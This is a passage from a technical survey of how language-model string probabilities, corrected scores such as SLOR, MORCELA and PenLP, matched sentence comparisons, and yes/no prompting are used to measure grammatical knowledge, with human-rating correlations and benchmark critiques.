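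Surprisal is the frequency term minus PMI, so SLOR removes the frequency term and keeps the PMI term. Grammar affects PMI, but so do collocation, idiom and plausibility. With the invented probabilities, "He kicked the pail" had about 14 bits more surprisal than "He kicked the bucket" after a description of a long illness. If "bucket" is four times as common as "pail", SLOR removes the 2 bits due to frequency and keeps the other 12. An agreement error added only 5 bits in the earlier examples, so SLOR could easily rank "He kick the bucket" above "He kicked the pail".

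Correcting for frequency and length does not remove the effect of plausibility on the ranking of two sentences that contain the same words. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" have the same u and ℓ, so the mean, SLOR and MORCELA all rank them as raw log probability does. The same holds for "a glass of cold water" and "a glass of water cold".

### Agreement with human ratings

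Lau and colleagues tested SLOR and other scores before transformers became standard. They took sentences from the British National Corpus and Wikipedia and used a program to translate them into another language and back, which introduced many kinds of errors. Native speakers then rated the results. The researchers trained several models on about 100 million words each and correlated the models' scores with the average ratings. They also tested 133 examples from a syntax textbook, after removing sentences that were odd in meaning. The table gives the correlations for a recurrent neural network, usually their best model on the translated sentences. The last column estimates how well one person's ratings match the average of everyone else's.

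| Sentences | Log probability | Mean log probability | SLOR | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.67–0.71 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.74–0.78 |
| German Wikipedia | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.76–0.77 |
| Spanish Wikipedia | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.70–0.73 |
| Russian Wikipedia | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Textbook examples | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73–0.78 |

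SLOR did better than raw log probability on every set of translated sentences but worse on the textbook examples. Those examples have fewer than ten words and often go wrong at a single word, so there was less variation in length to correct, and dividing by length may have hurt. When the researchers scored each textbook example by its least probable word, relative to that word's frequency, even a model that uses only the preceding word reached 0.45, while the recurrent network reached only 0.02.

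Lau and colleagues concluded that grammatical knowledge could be probabilistic. Their results more directly support the weaker claim that a corrected probability predicts acceptability fairly well. Ratings of badly translated sentences reflect awkward wording and garbled meaning as well as grammar, and all three still affect SLOR.

Jing, Kelly and Reitter (2019), in *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?*, found that SLOR did poorly on 744 sentences from essays by learners of English. Subtracting the unigram term without dividing by length worked better. However, they first rescaled each log probability to lie between 0 and 1 and adjusted it for spelling mistakes. Dividing by length raises the scores of long sentences when the scores are negative but lowers them when they are positive, so the result is weak evidence against the standard formula.

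Tjuatja and colleagues provide stronger evidence that SLOR's corrections are the wrong size. They used 1,450 rated sentences from *Linguistic Inquiry*, also the source of Hu and colleagues' English ratings. The sentences came from pairs, one acceptable and one unacceptable, with equally plausible meanings. The average standardised rating was 1.19 for "It is silly for one to sing in the shower" and −1.11 for "It seems a cat to be in the tree". For Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters and OPT models of up to 30 billion, the researchers repeatedly fitted β and γ on four fifths of the sentences and measured how well the resulting scores correlated with ratings on the remaining fifth.

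MORCELA beat SLOR for every model. It gained most on Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, where its correlation with the ratings was up to 0.33 higher than that of raw log probability and up to 0.17 higher than that of SLOR. To estimate a ceiling, the researchers randomly split each sentence's ratings into two groups, whose averages correlated at 0.86. MORCELA closed about 46% of the gap between SLOR and that ceiling. The table shows the fitted values for some of the models, with γ in the paper's own units.

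| Model | β | γ | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 0.892 | 8.2 | 0.375 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.830 | 9.8 | 0.569 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.699 | 11.6 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.645 | 11.6 | 0.664 |
| OPT-125M | 0.743 | 13.4 | 0.606 |
| OPT-30B | 0.611 | 14.2 | 0.653 |

Since β was below 1 and γ above 0 for every model, Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that SLOR overcorrects for both frequency and length. Larger models generally needed a smaller β and a larger γ, so SLOR suits them least. Length mattered more than frequency. For Pythia-12B, fitting γ alone gave about three quarters of MORCELA's reduction in squared error relative to SLOR, while fitting β alone gave about 4%. Fitting both was worthwhile for every Pythia model except the smallest, even after a penalty for the extra parameter.

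The fitted values may also reflect people's preferences, because the regression predicts human ratings. If people slightly dislike sentences with rare words, the best β will be below 1 even if a model's probabilities contain the full frequency effect. Likewise, if people prefer short sentences, γ will be positive. Tjuatja and colleagues assume that frequency and length barely affect people's ratings. The trend with model size doesn't depend on that assumption, because the ratings were the same for every model.

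To explain the trend, the researchers measured how strongly the probability of a token in context depended on its unigram frequency, using about 100 million tokens of text. The dependence was generally weaker in larger Pythia models, which were better at predicting rare tokens from context. The name of a chemical, for example, is rare in general but much less surprising in a chemistry article.

The right β may therefore also depend on the sentences. In *FreqBLiMP*, surprisal rose at least as much as word rarity would predict, probably because a program filled the sentences with random vocabulary, which gives a model little help in predicting a rare word. Values of β fitted to linguists' examples might correct too little for such sentences. MORCELA also needs human ratings before it can score anything, so it is more useful for measuring the influence of frequency and length than for judging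 sentences in a language or style that nobody has rated.

### Which score suits transformers

Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, reviews this work and reports that SLOR was the most successful score for the older models, while a different one, PenLP, was best for the transformers BERT and XLNet. PenLP corrects only for length, and does so more gently than the mean:

PenLP = p / ((5 + ℓ) / 6)^0.8

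The divisor is about 1.5 for a 5-token sentence and 3.1 for a 20-token sentence, so it only roughly doubles when length quadruples. This fits the later finding that dividing by the full length overcorrects.

The comparison comes from Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*. They collected ratings for 50 Wikipedia sentences and four machine-translated versions of each, 250 sentences in total. The table gives the correlations when neither people nor models saw any preceding text. XLNet appears twice because it can predict a word from the left context alone or from both sides.

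| Model | Log probability | Mean log probability | PenLP | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (left context) | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| XLNet (left context) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| XLNet (both sides) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| BERT (both sides) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

One person's ratings correlated with the average of the others at 0.75, so BERT came close to a typical rater. But BERT's score is not a true string probability, because BERT predicts each word from the words on both sides, and the products of these predictions do not add up to 1 over all sentences. Using both sides may help in judging acceptability, since a word that looks odd at first can make sense by the end of the sentence, but it also means the result does not bear on the argument about string probability.

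The evidence is mixed for models that read from left to right, as most current language models do. PenLP was far better than SLOR for GPT-2 without context but no better for XLNet. When GPT-2 also received the three preceding sentences, SLOR reached 0.60 and PenLP 0.58. More recent work by Jang and colleagues, covered in Lappin's review, found correlations of 0.72 to 0.79 between human ratings and normalised log probabilities from open models that process both images and text. Those are rank correlations on different sentences, so they do not show which correction is best.

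### Five scores on unpaired sentences

A score can correlate highly with ratings without separating grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues tested whether five scores separate the two. V is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary.

| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Log probability | p |
| Comparison with uniform random tokens | p + ℓ log V |
| Comparison with tokens drawn by frequency | p − u |
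| SLOR | (p − u) / ℓ |
| Mean log probability | p / ℓ |

The second and third scores are Bayes factors, which here measure how much more probable a string is under the language model than under a rival process that produces random tokens. They should be high for grammatical sentences. Both scores tend to grow with sentence length unless they are divided by it. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so in the uniform version each token adds 15.6 bits minus its surprisal, and any token with a surprisal below 15.6 bits raises the total.

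Hu and colleagues expected such corrections to help because they reduce the variation in message probability. Subtracting u narrows the spread of scores if u and p rise and fall together and u does not vary too much:

σ(p − u)² = σ(p)² + σ(u)² − 2ρ · σ(p) · σ(u)

Here σ is a standard deviation and ρ is the correlation between p and u. Suppose that σ(p) is 20 bits, σ(u) is 30 bits and ρ is 0.9. The correction then reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 20 bits to about 14.8. If an error adds 10 bits and the scores are normally distributed, the AUC rises from 0.64 to 0.68, so a substantial correction can improve separation only slightly.

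The researchers pooled five collections of sentences, including BLiMP, linguists' examples and deliberately implausible sentences. They estimated token frequencies from a million web documents because they did not have the training text of GPT-2 or Llama-3-70B. SLOR and mean log probability consistently did best, which suggests that correcting for length helps somewhat. Neither score exceeded the 0.75 limit mentioned earlier, whereas accuracy on minimal pairs was about 80%.

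The two results are compatible because a matched pair also cancels collocation and plausibility, whereas SLOR estimates a sentence's expected surprisal from only its length and individual words. The differences in collocation and plausibility that SLOR leaves in place are large enough to hide many errors. Hu and colleagues also note that anyone can build a collection that defeats a given correction. For example, a collection of grammatical sentences full of common words and ungrammatical ones full of rare words would work against subtracting u.

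The two figures are closer than the terms "poor separation" and "high accuracy" suggest. Both measure how often a grammatical sentence outscores an ungrammatical one, though on partly different sentences. The more practical difference arises when someone has to judge a single sentence. If scores for both kinds of sentence were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUC of 0.75 would mean that even the best threshold classified only about 68% of sentences correctly in a balanced collection, where guessing would get 50%.

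## Comparisons that hold the other influences constant

A matched comparison measures the difference in surprisal between a sentence and another with the same words, length or message, so whatever the two share cancels out. Unlike SLOR and MORCELA, it does not have to estimate the effects of word frequency and length. The table lists four designs, from weakest to strongest.

| Design | What cancels | What can remain |
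|---|---|---|
| Change one word | The other words and most of the message | Frequency, token count and collocations of the changed word |
| Reorder the same words | Word frequency and usually token count | Collocation, and plausibility if the meaning changes |
| Put the same critical word after two beginnings | Frequency and token count of the critical word | Associations between that word and words in the beginnings |
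| Cross two changes in four sentences | Whatever each change does regardless of the other | Effects of particular combinations |

### Changing a word, or the order of the words

Most minimal pairs change one word, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim", and the two verb forms may differ in frequency and in number of tokens. Benchmarks usually match the number of words because sentence length affects the score, as *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets* (2024) notes, but sentences with the same number of words can still differ in number of tokens. According to *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025), representing a string as two tokens instead of one reliably lowers its log probability, although the number of tokens would make no difference in an accurate model.

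*TatBLiMP* (2026) is a benchmark of sentence pairs in Tatar, a Turkic language. The two sentences in a pair differ by only one morpheme, the altered word is always a real Tatar word form, and a native speaker checked every pair. One real word form can still be much rarer than another, so the paper goes too far in concluding that models fail pairs because of grammar and not because a string is rare. Around a quarter of the grammatical sentences come from Tatar prose and poetry, and a model trained on those texts could assign them higher probability because it memorized them.

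Reordering words, as in "cold water" and "water cold", removes the difference in word frequency but changes which words are neighbours. *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, by Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, compares "The painting that the artist who lived long ago painted deteriorated" with a version that ends in "deteriorated painted". The second version has the same words, but it means that the artist deteriorated and the painting painted. The phrase "who lived long ago" limits the problem of changed neighbours by separating "artist" from the verbs, so a model cannot succeed just because "artist painted" is a more familiar sequence than "artist deteriorated". GPT-2 gave the sensible version lower surprisal in 85.7% of cases. Both versions are grammatical, so the test uses plausibility to check whether the model connects each verb with the right noun.

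### The same word after two beginnings

If the critical word stays the same and only the words before it change, its frequency term is identical in both sentences and cancels exactly. The tokeniser also splits the word in the same way both times. (A small part of the leading-space problem can survive if a longer word such as "matron" is likelier after one beginning than after the other.)

Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues derive what remains. Suppose that a word w can follow a beginning C only if C has some structural property X. In "The old man the walls" and "The old manned the walls", X is the property that the third word is a verb. The probability of w is then

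P(w | C) = P(w | X, C) · P(X | C) + P(w | not X, C) · P(not X | C)

The second product is close to zero, because w hardly ever occurs without X. Taking the negative logarithm of the rest gives

surprisal(w in C) ≈ −log P(w | X, C) − log P(X | C)

The term −log P(w | X, C) depends on the vocabulary, here on how often people man walls as opposed to ships or barricades. It should be about the same for "man" and "manned", so it cancels when one surprisal is subtracted from the other. This leaves the difference in −log P(X | C), which reflects how much probability the model gives the structure after each beginning. The approximation is a little rough for this pair, since "The old man the walls protected" could also begin a sentence.

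The weakness of the design is that a word in one beginning may make the critical word more likely by association alone. "Ever", for example, needs a negative expression in the right structural position. It is grammatical in "No senator that supported the measure has ever found any support" but not if the sentence starts with "The senator". A model could pass this comparison merely because "no" and "ever" often occur in the same sentence. Wilcox, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Supervision Improves Learning of Non-Local Grammatical Dependencies*, therefore added "The senator that supported no measure has ever found any support", which is ungrammatical because "no" is in the wrong place. Before "ever", it has the same seven words as the correct sentence in a different order.

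Earlier work had found that, in two large LSTMs, a misplaced "no" lowered the surprisal of words like "ever" at least as much as a correctly placed one. In the 2019 experiment, two models trained with grammatical annotations gave "ever" lower surprisal after the correct beginning in 85% and 88% of the 27 items. An LSTM trained on the same text without annotations did significantly worse, and no model did better than chance on "any". All three were trained on fewer than a million words, so the result is weak evidence about current models, but the control is worth copying.

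### A question word and its gap

In "I know what the lion devoured at sunrise", no object follows the verb because "what" is its object. Linguists call the question word the filler and the empty position the gap. Each requires the other, so a test should check both requirements. Wilcox, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *What do RNN Language Models Learn about Filler-Gap Dependencies?*, checked both with four versions of each sentence. The surprisals in the table are invented values for the words "at sunrise".

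| Sentence | Filler | Gap | Grammatical? | Surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a. I know that the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | No | No | Yes | 12 |
| b. I know what the lion devoured a gazelle at sunrise. | Yes | No | No | 13 |
| c. I know that the lion devoured at sunrise. | No | Yes | No | 17 |
| d. I know what the lion devoured at sunrise. | Yes | Yes | Yes | 14 |

Sentence d is grammatical but has more surprisal than the ungrammatical sentence b, because a time phrase straight after "devoured" is unusual. The design gets around this by asking how the effect of "what" changes when there is a gap. Without a gap, replacing "that" with "what" adds 1 bit, and with a gap it removes 3. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

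(S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c)) = (13 − 12) − (14 − 17) = 4 bits

*What Syntactic Structures block Dependencies in RNN Language Models?* (2019) gives about 4 bits as typical for simple sentences of this kind.

To see what cancels, let B be the surprisal in sentence a, F the amount that "what" adds regardless of the gap, and G the amount that a gap adds regardless of the question word. If a filler and a gap together save I bits, the four surprisals are B, B + F, B + G and B + F + G − I, and

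(S(b) − S(a)) − (S(d) − S(c)) = F − (F − I) = I

In the example, F is 1, G is 5 and I is 4. The frequency of "sunrise", the oddness of "devoured at" and the plausibility of lions eating gazelles disappear. Only influences that depend on the combination of question word and gap remain, including grammar. But familiarity alone could also produce an interaction when an expression contains both, such as "what she is made of".

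The 2018 study found positive interactions in two LSTMs for gaps in subject, object and prepositional positions. The interaction was exactly zero in a 5-gram model. In a further test, with up to 12 extra words between filler and gap, about 86% of the interactions were positive. Some positions, which linguists call islands, do not allow a gap. For example, "What did Rebecca believe you claimed that the professor discussed?" is grammatical, but "What did Rebecca believe your claim that the professor discussed?" is not. A model that has learned this restriction should show little or no interaction in islands. The LSTMs showed evidence of learning it for three of the four island types tested. According to *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), researchers have since extended the results to transformers, although surprisal may not directly reflect a model's internal representations. Wilcox and colleagues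 said in 2018 that they were testing whether the models track the dependency at all, not whether anyone could use the outputs to classify sentences.

### What a single interaction can hide

A model that has learned only half of the dependency can still produce an interaction of 4 bits. Suppose that surprisal without a gap were 12 bits with or without "what", and that surprisal with a gap were 18 bits without "what" and 14 bits with it. "What" would then make a gap less surprising without making the model expect one, and the interaction would still be 4 bits. *Hierarchical Representation in Neural Language Models* (2019) reports the two effects of the question word separately for this reason.

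*How well do LSTM language models learn filler-gap dependencies?* (Ozaki, Yurovsky and Levin, 2022) proposes two stricter tests. In the "flip" test, "what" must raise surprisal when there is no gap and lower it when there is one. In the "divide" test, both grammatical sentences must have lower surprisal than both ungrammatical ones. The figures in the table above pass the flip test but fail the divide test, because the grammatical sentence d has a surprisal of 14 bits and the ungrammatical sentence b has 13. Failing the divide test is weaker evidence against a model, because the test is affected by differences between unrelated wordings, which the interaction removes.

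When Ozaki and colleagues reanalysed the 2018 data, surprisal near the gap reversed in every condition. Average surprisal over the whole clause, and SLOR, reversed in only one model and one gap position. One reason may be that "know that" and "know what" differ in frequency, which can affect the probabilities of all later words. Measuring more words gives such differences more chances to affect the result.

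The choice of critical word matters even more, as in tests of GPT-2 on parasitic gaps, where one question word fills two gaps. In "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon", both "about" and "amuse" lack an object. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir compared the surprisal of an object such as "you" with that of an adverb such as "soon" in the same position. Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Exploring Gaps in the APS*, give GPT-2's surprisals for one of their items.

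| Question word | Surprisal of "you" (bits) | Surprisal of "soon" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| who | 4.14 | 22.98 |
| that | 5.77 | 23.34 |

After "who", a model that knows the construction should prefer "soon", which shows that there is a gap after "bother". GPT-2 prefers "you" by 18.84 bits. Pistotti and colleagues suggest that this is because "soon" is less frequent, but frequency alone would explain the result only if "you" were about 470,000 times as common. Much of the difference probably arises because "soon" is an odd word straight after "bother". Taking the difference between the two rows removes these influences and leaves −1.27 bits, so GPT-2 still fails the item. However, the sentences with "that" also contain an extra name, so the question word is not the only thing that changes.

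Pistotti and colleagues wrote new items with all eight combinations of the question word and the two gaps, and compared surprisal only between identical critical words. On 33 items, "who" lowered GPT-2's surprisal by 2.6 bits when both positions were empty and by 3.5 bits when only the later one was, but raised it by 4.2 bits when neither was empty. On the same items, the direct preference for the gap was correct 51.5% of the time, no better than chance, while the interaction was positive 87.9% of the time. These three measurements would lead to quite different conclusions about what GPT-2 has learned.

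In a companion paper, *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025) attribute some of the earlier failures to ambiguous items. For example, "John's talking to" can mean either "John is talking to" or the talking that John does. Removing such items raised the share of correct direct preferences only from 5.6% to 7.0%, and the share of positive interactions from 68.8% to 72.9%. With ten rewritten items, the shares were 60% and 80%. The rise in direct preferences may have little to do with ambiguity, because the new items replace objects like "you" with names like "Anna", which are rarer and so more likely to have higher surprisal than "soon".

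### Leaks in the benchmarks

BLiMP's templates produce odd sentences, but Warstadt and colleagues reasoned that the oddity affects both members of a pair. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) reply that nobody can rule out an interaction between implausibility and the grammatical rule under test. They also cite evidence that implausibility affects people's choices even when they compare two sentences directly. As in the two-by-two design, subtraction removes an influence only if it adds the same amount to both sentences.

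Their larger complaint is that many pairs can be solved without any knowledge of sentence structure. In four of the six subject-verb agreement paradigms, the verb directly follows its subject, and in the other two, always picking the leftmost noun works. They wrote one simple rule for each of the 67 paradigms, usually about the position or presence of a word. Together the rules reached 84% accuracy on BLiMP, and 94% on Zorro, a simpler benchmark for models trained on speech to children. Choosing the sentence whose third-to-last word is "the" solves one Zorro paradigm completely. The rules show that a high average on BLiMP could come from something other than grammar, though they don't prove that models work this way, since people wrote them with the test items in view.

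As an alternative, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend a collection of 519 sentence types from *Linguistic Inquiry* and a syntax textbook by David Adger. Each type comes in eight versions with different words, all plausible and rated by people. On 2,391 pairs from this collection, every model tested trailed people by more than it did on BLiMP. A model based on three-word sequences and scored with SLOR did about as well as small transformers trained on child-directed speech and similar text. Across the eight versions of a sentence type, human ratings varied by 0.29 standard deviations on average, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.45 to 0.55.

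Hu and colleagues say this study risks underestimating models because the sentences in its pairs are not closely matched in message. For example, "It seems that Melissa is happy" is contrasted with "Melissa seems that is happy", which differs in more than one word. Their objection can explain some of the lost accuracy, and also the variation, since eight sentences with different words express messages of different probability. It does not answer the criticism that simple rules can solve BLiMP's easier paradigms.

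The labels can be wrong. The textbook and journal collection marks "Sarah accurately counted the change" as the unacceptable partner of "Sarah counted the change accurately", but people rated them almost equally (1.21 and 1.23 on a standardised scale). For *BLiMP-RO*, a Romanian benchmark, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) had at least 50 native speakers judge every hand-written pair. After the researchers removed 13 faulty items, some with an unintended second error, speakers chose the intended sentence in 96% of trials. The researchers then used Claude Opus 5.5 to write about 6,000 more pairs for the same 50 constructions, and human annotators checked them. EuroLLM, a multilingual model with 9 billion parameters, scored 82% on the hand-written pairs and 91% on the new ones. The other pretrained models also did better on the new pairs, so a score depends heavily on who wrote the items,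 even when people have approved them.

A benchmark can cover less than its size suggests. BLiMP has 7,000 pairs in seven paradigms for words like "ever" and "any", but *BLiMPPI* points out that every pair tests "ever". A model's result on these pairs may reflect what it has learned about one word.

Preceding text can also change the outcome, even when it is the same for both sentences. Sinha, Gauthier and colleagues (2022), in *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context*, put up to about 1,000 tokens of text before BLiMP pairs and scored GPT-2 and five OPT models. Grammatical sentences from the same paradigm raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points. Ungrammatical sentences from the same paradigm lowered it by more than 70 points in the largest model, OPT-6.7B, far below chance. Ungrammatical sentences from other paradigms lowered it by up to 20 points, and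 unrelated Wikipedia text made almost no difference. Shared words did not explain the pattern, so the models had apparently picked up the kind of error from the preceding sentences and continued it. Running test items one after another in the same context window can therefore give different results from scoring each alone.

### Comparing a sentence with its small variants

All of these designs need someone to choose the second sentence. *LM-Critic*, by Michihiro Yasunaga, Jure Leskovec and Percy Liang, uses a program instead. The program makes random small edits to a sentence, usually 100 of them, and the paper's neighbourhood test accepts the sentence only if GPT-2 assigns it a higher probability than its variants. Some edits insert, delete, replace or swap single characters, and others insert, delete or replace a word, such as an article.

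The researchers tested this on about 600 faulty sentences and their corrections, from Wikipedia, Yahoo! Answers and essays by learners of English. GPT-2 gave the correction a higher probability than the faulty sentence in 94.7% of pairs. The neighbourhood test is harder because it involves judging each sentence without its known counterpart, and its results depend heavily on the choice of edits.

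| Edits the program tries | Correct sentences that pass (%) | Faulty sentences that fail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Single characters only | 90.1 | 36.8 |
| Characters, and word edits that mostly preserve meaning | 75.5 | 65.1 |
| Characters, and all word edits | 10.2 | 95.5 |

When the program tries only a few kinds of edit, it often misses the correction and accepts the faulty sentence. Trying many kinds makes it reject some correct sentences, because it finds other grammatical sentences that happen to be more probable. Adding or deleting "not", for example, usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a different meaning. Even the middle setting rejected a correct sentence in which a band "toured" with Green Day, because the version with "tour" was more probable. The middle setting's F0.5 scores, which combine precision and recall with more weight on precision, were about 70 for both correct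 and faulty sentences, compared with about 55 for a fixed threshold on probability.

Idioms can make a grammatical sentence fail the test, because they make a neighbouring sentence much more probable. "Tell him to break a log" would very probably fail because it is one letter away from "Tell him to break a leg". "I sued the bathroom" would fail because it is close to "I used the bathroom".

The test also fails in the opposite direction when an error is common. If 60% of writers made the same mistake in expressing some message and the rest wrote the correct sentence, the faulty sentence would be 1.5 times as probable, so the test would accept it and reject the correct one. Few errors are that common, but punctuation errors come close. GPT-2 gave a higher probability to a sentence about a video "filmed on January 22 and" due to premiere later than to the annotators' version, which has a comma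 before "and". Leaving out that comma may not be an error, and a test based on probability will favor whichever form is more common.

### A procedure for one test item

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model makes verbs agree with distant subjects, and starts with the sentence "The guard near the two old doors listens".

1. Vary the words. Write perhaps 40 sets of sentences on this pattern with different nouns, phrases and verbs. The test suites that Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues describe typically have 20 to 40 sets.
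2. Match frequency and tokens. "Guard" and "guards" should be about equally common, to avoid the problem with one moon and several moons. Each verb form should also be a single token for every model, since splitting off the "s" would bias the scores.
3. Add a grammatical control. "The candle near the two old doors listens" keeps the grammar and the critical word but makes no sense.
4. Ask native speakers to judge the sentences, and discard sets with a second error or a second reading. "Listen" is safer than "need" because it is rarely a noun.
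5. Read surprisal at the verb, scoring every sentence without any other test sentence before it. In BLiMP, 40 of the 67 paradigms already have labels for the word where the sentences diverge, as *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* notes.
6. Run several models, including a 5-gram model as a check. Its four words of context are "the two old doors", so it cannot tell "guard" from "guards" and should show no effect.

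Invented results for one set might look like this.

| Beginning | Surprisal of "listens" (bits) | Surprisal of "listen" (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| The guard near the two old doors | 13 | 16 |
| The guards near the two old doors | 17 | 12 |
| The candle near the two old doors | 19 | 21 |
| The candles near the two old doors | 22 | 18 |

For guards, the wrong number adds 4 bits to each verb form (17 − 13 and 16 − 12). Implausibility adds 6 bits, so the grammatical sentence about a listening candle has more surprisal than the ungrammatical one about guards. A researcher who judged grammaticality only by the size of the surprisal would get this set wrong. But the wrong number still adds 3 bits for candles. If the model had merely learned which verbs go with guards, that effect should have disappeared, because candles do not listen, whether there is one or several.

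Accuracy alone doesn't show the size of an effect. Suppose that across the 40 sets one model's agreement effect averages 4 bits with a standard deviation of 3, and another's averages 1 bit with a standard deviation of 0.75. If the effects are normally distributed, both models choose correctly about 91% of the time. Cohen's d, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is also the same for both, at 1.33. Wilcox and colleagues used it in 2019 to measure consistency, alongside the size in bits. But the first model typically gives the correct verb 16 times the probability of the incorrect one, and the second only twice. The smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that the second model learned the rule less well if its training text contained more of these errors.

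## Asking the model, or reading its hidden states, instead

Researchers have asked language models whether a single sentence is grammatical, as one might ask a speaker. They have also trained classifiers to judge single sentences from a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for each token before predicting the next one.

### Asking for a yes or a no

The dispute over matched pairs began with a test that used direct questions. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked three OpenAI models "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" about 80 sentences from eight constructions. Half of the sentences were ungrammatical, and each question was repeated ten times.

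| Model | Correct (%) | "Yes" answers (%) | "Yes" to grammatical sentences (%) | "Yes" to ungrammatical sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 69 | 51 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.6 | 89.1 | 95 | 84 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0 | 75.0 | 82 | 68 |

The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them, because the test was balanced. A model that answers "yes" 89.1% of the time on a balanced test can get at most 60.9% right, even if every "no" is for an ungrammatical sentence. Bias towards "yes" therefore explains much of text-davinci-003's low score. Bias doesn't explain the result for text-davinci-002, which could have reached 90% with the same number of "yes" answers.

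The models' answers were also inconsistent. Of the ten answers about each sentence, an average of 1.84 differed from the more common one. Dentella and colleagues argue that anyone who has learned a rule should apply it consistently. But the models ran on default settings, which normally select words partly at random, so random selection may explain some of the inconsistency.

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, argued that asking a model about grammaticality tests both whether it can distinguish grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones and whether it can report the distinction. They compared probabilities with answers in six models, using 735 sentence pairs from BLiMP and another collection, and probabilities nearly always gave better results. When the question concerned one sentence at a time, the comparison partly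 favored probabilities, because that method used both sentences in a matched pair. Probabilities still generally did better when the question showed both sentences and asked which was better.

Hu and Levy suggest treating a model's string probabilities as its competence and its answers as its performance, by analogy with Chomsky's distinction between knowledge and use. They contrast this with Katzir's view that a model's behaviour directly reflects its competence, since extra time would not help it correct a mistake. Whichever view is right, a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model has not learned a rule.

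The wording of the question matters too. In the 2023 experiment people had to press one of two keys, while the models could reply freely. In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) gave four models the instructions that people had seen. Only text-davinci-002 still had a bias towards "yes". Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 remained near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than the human participants. Some labels were also debatable. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which counted as ungrammatical.

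Dentella (2024) repeated the exercise with Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4, and the published version, *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, maintains that these models still could not identify errors consistently. All three models are now several generations old.

Models can favour "yes" or "no" whatever the question is about. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a general bias towards "no" in English, German and Polish, on questions unrelated to grammar. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models strongly favour "yes" and others "no". A single answer therefore reflects both the model's judgment and its bias towards one answer.

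### Comparing the answers to a pair

A matched comparison can remove this bias. Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024), in *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, asked about each sentence of a pair separately and calculated

yes score = P("Yes") / [P("Yes") + P("No")]

The model passes if the grammatical sentence has the higher score. If the grammatical sentence scores 0.8 and the ungrammatical one scores 0.7, the pair counts as correct, even though the model would answer "yes" to both.

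On BLiMP, the best result for this method was 89.0%, from Qwen2, compared with 80.4% for the same model's log probabilities. That is slightly above the 88.6% for individual people but well below the 96.4% for a majority vote. Ide and colleagues conclude that Hu and Levy used questions that were too basic. Every method they tried did poorly on pairs in which the ungrammatical sentence is a reordering of the grammatical one.

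White and Arase applied the same yes score to *FreqBLiMP*, their version of BLiMP with controlled word frequency. The table shows accuracy averaged over their three frequency bands.

| Model | Log probability (%) | Yes score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.1 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.9 | 81.7 |
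| Qwen2.5-72B | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, instruction-tuned | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruction-tuned | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 75.2 | 87.2 |

Instruction tuning, further training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised the yes score in all three models and lowered the accuracy of Gemma's log probabilities by 18.5 points. White and Arase describe the loss in log-probability accuracy as consistent, but their figures show a small gain for Llama. They explain the loss by saying that after such training, the probability of a bare sentence partly reflects the format of a dialogue.

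Asking did not remove the influence of word frequency. Among the seven models without instruction tuning, accuracy fell by an average of 3.4 points from common to very rare words with the yes score, compared with 1.5 points with log probability. This is not very surprising, because the models must still know whether a rare verb takes an object. The yes score also loses the main advantage of asking, because someone must again supply a matched sentence.

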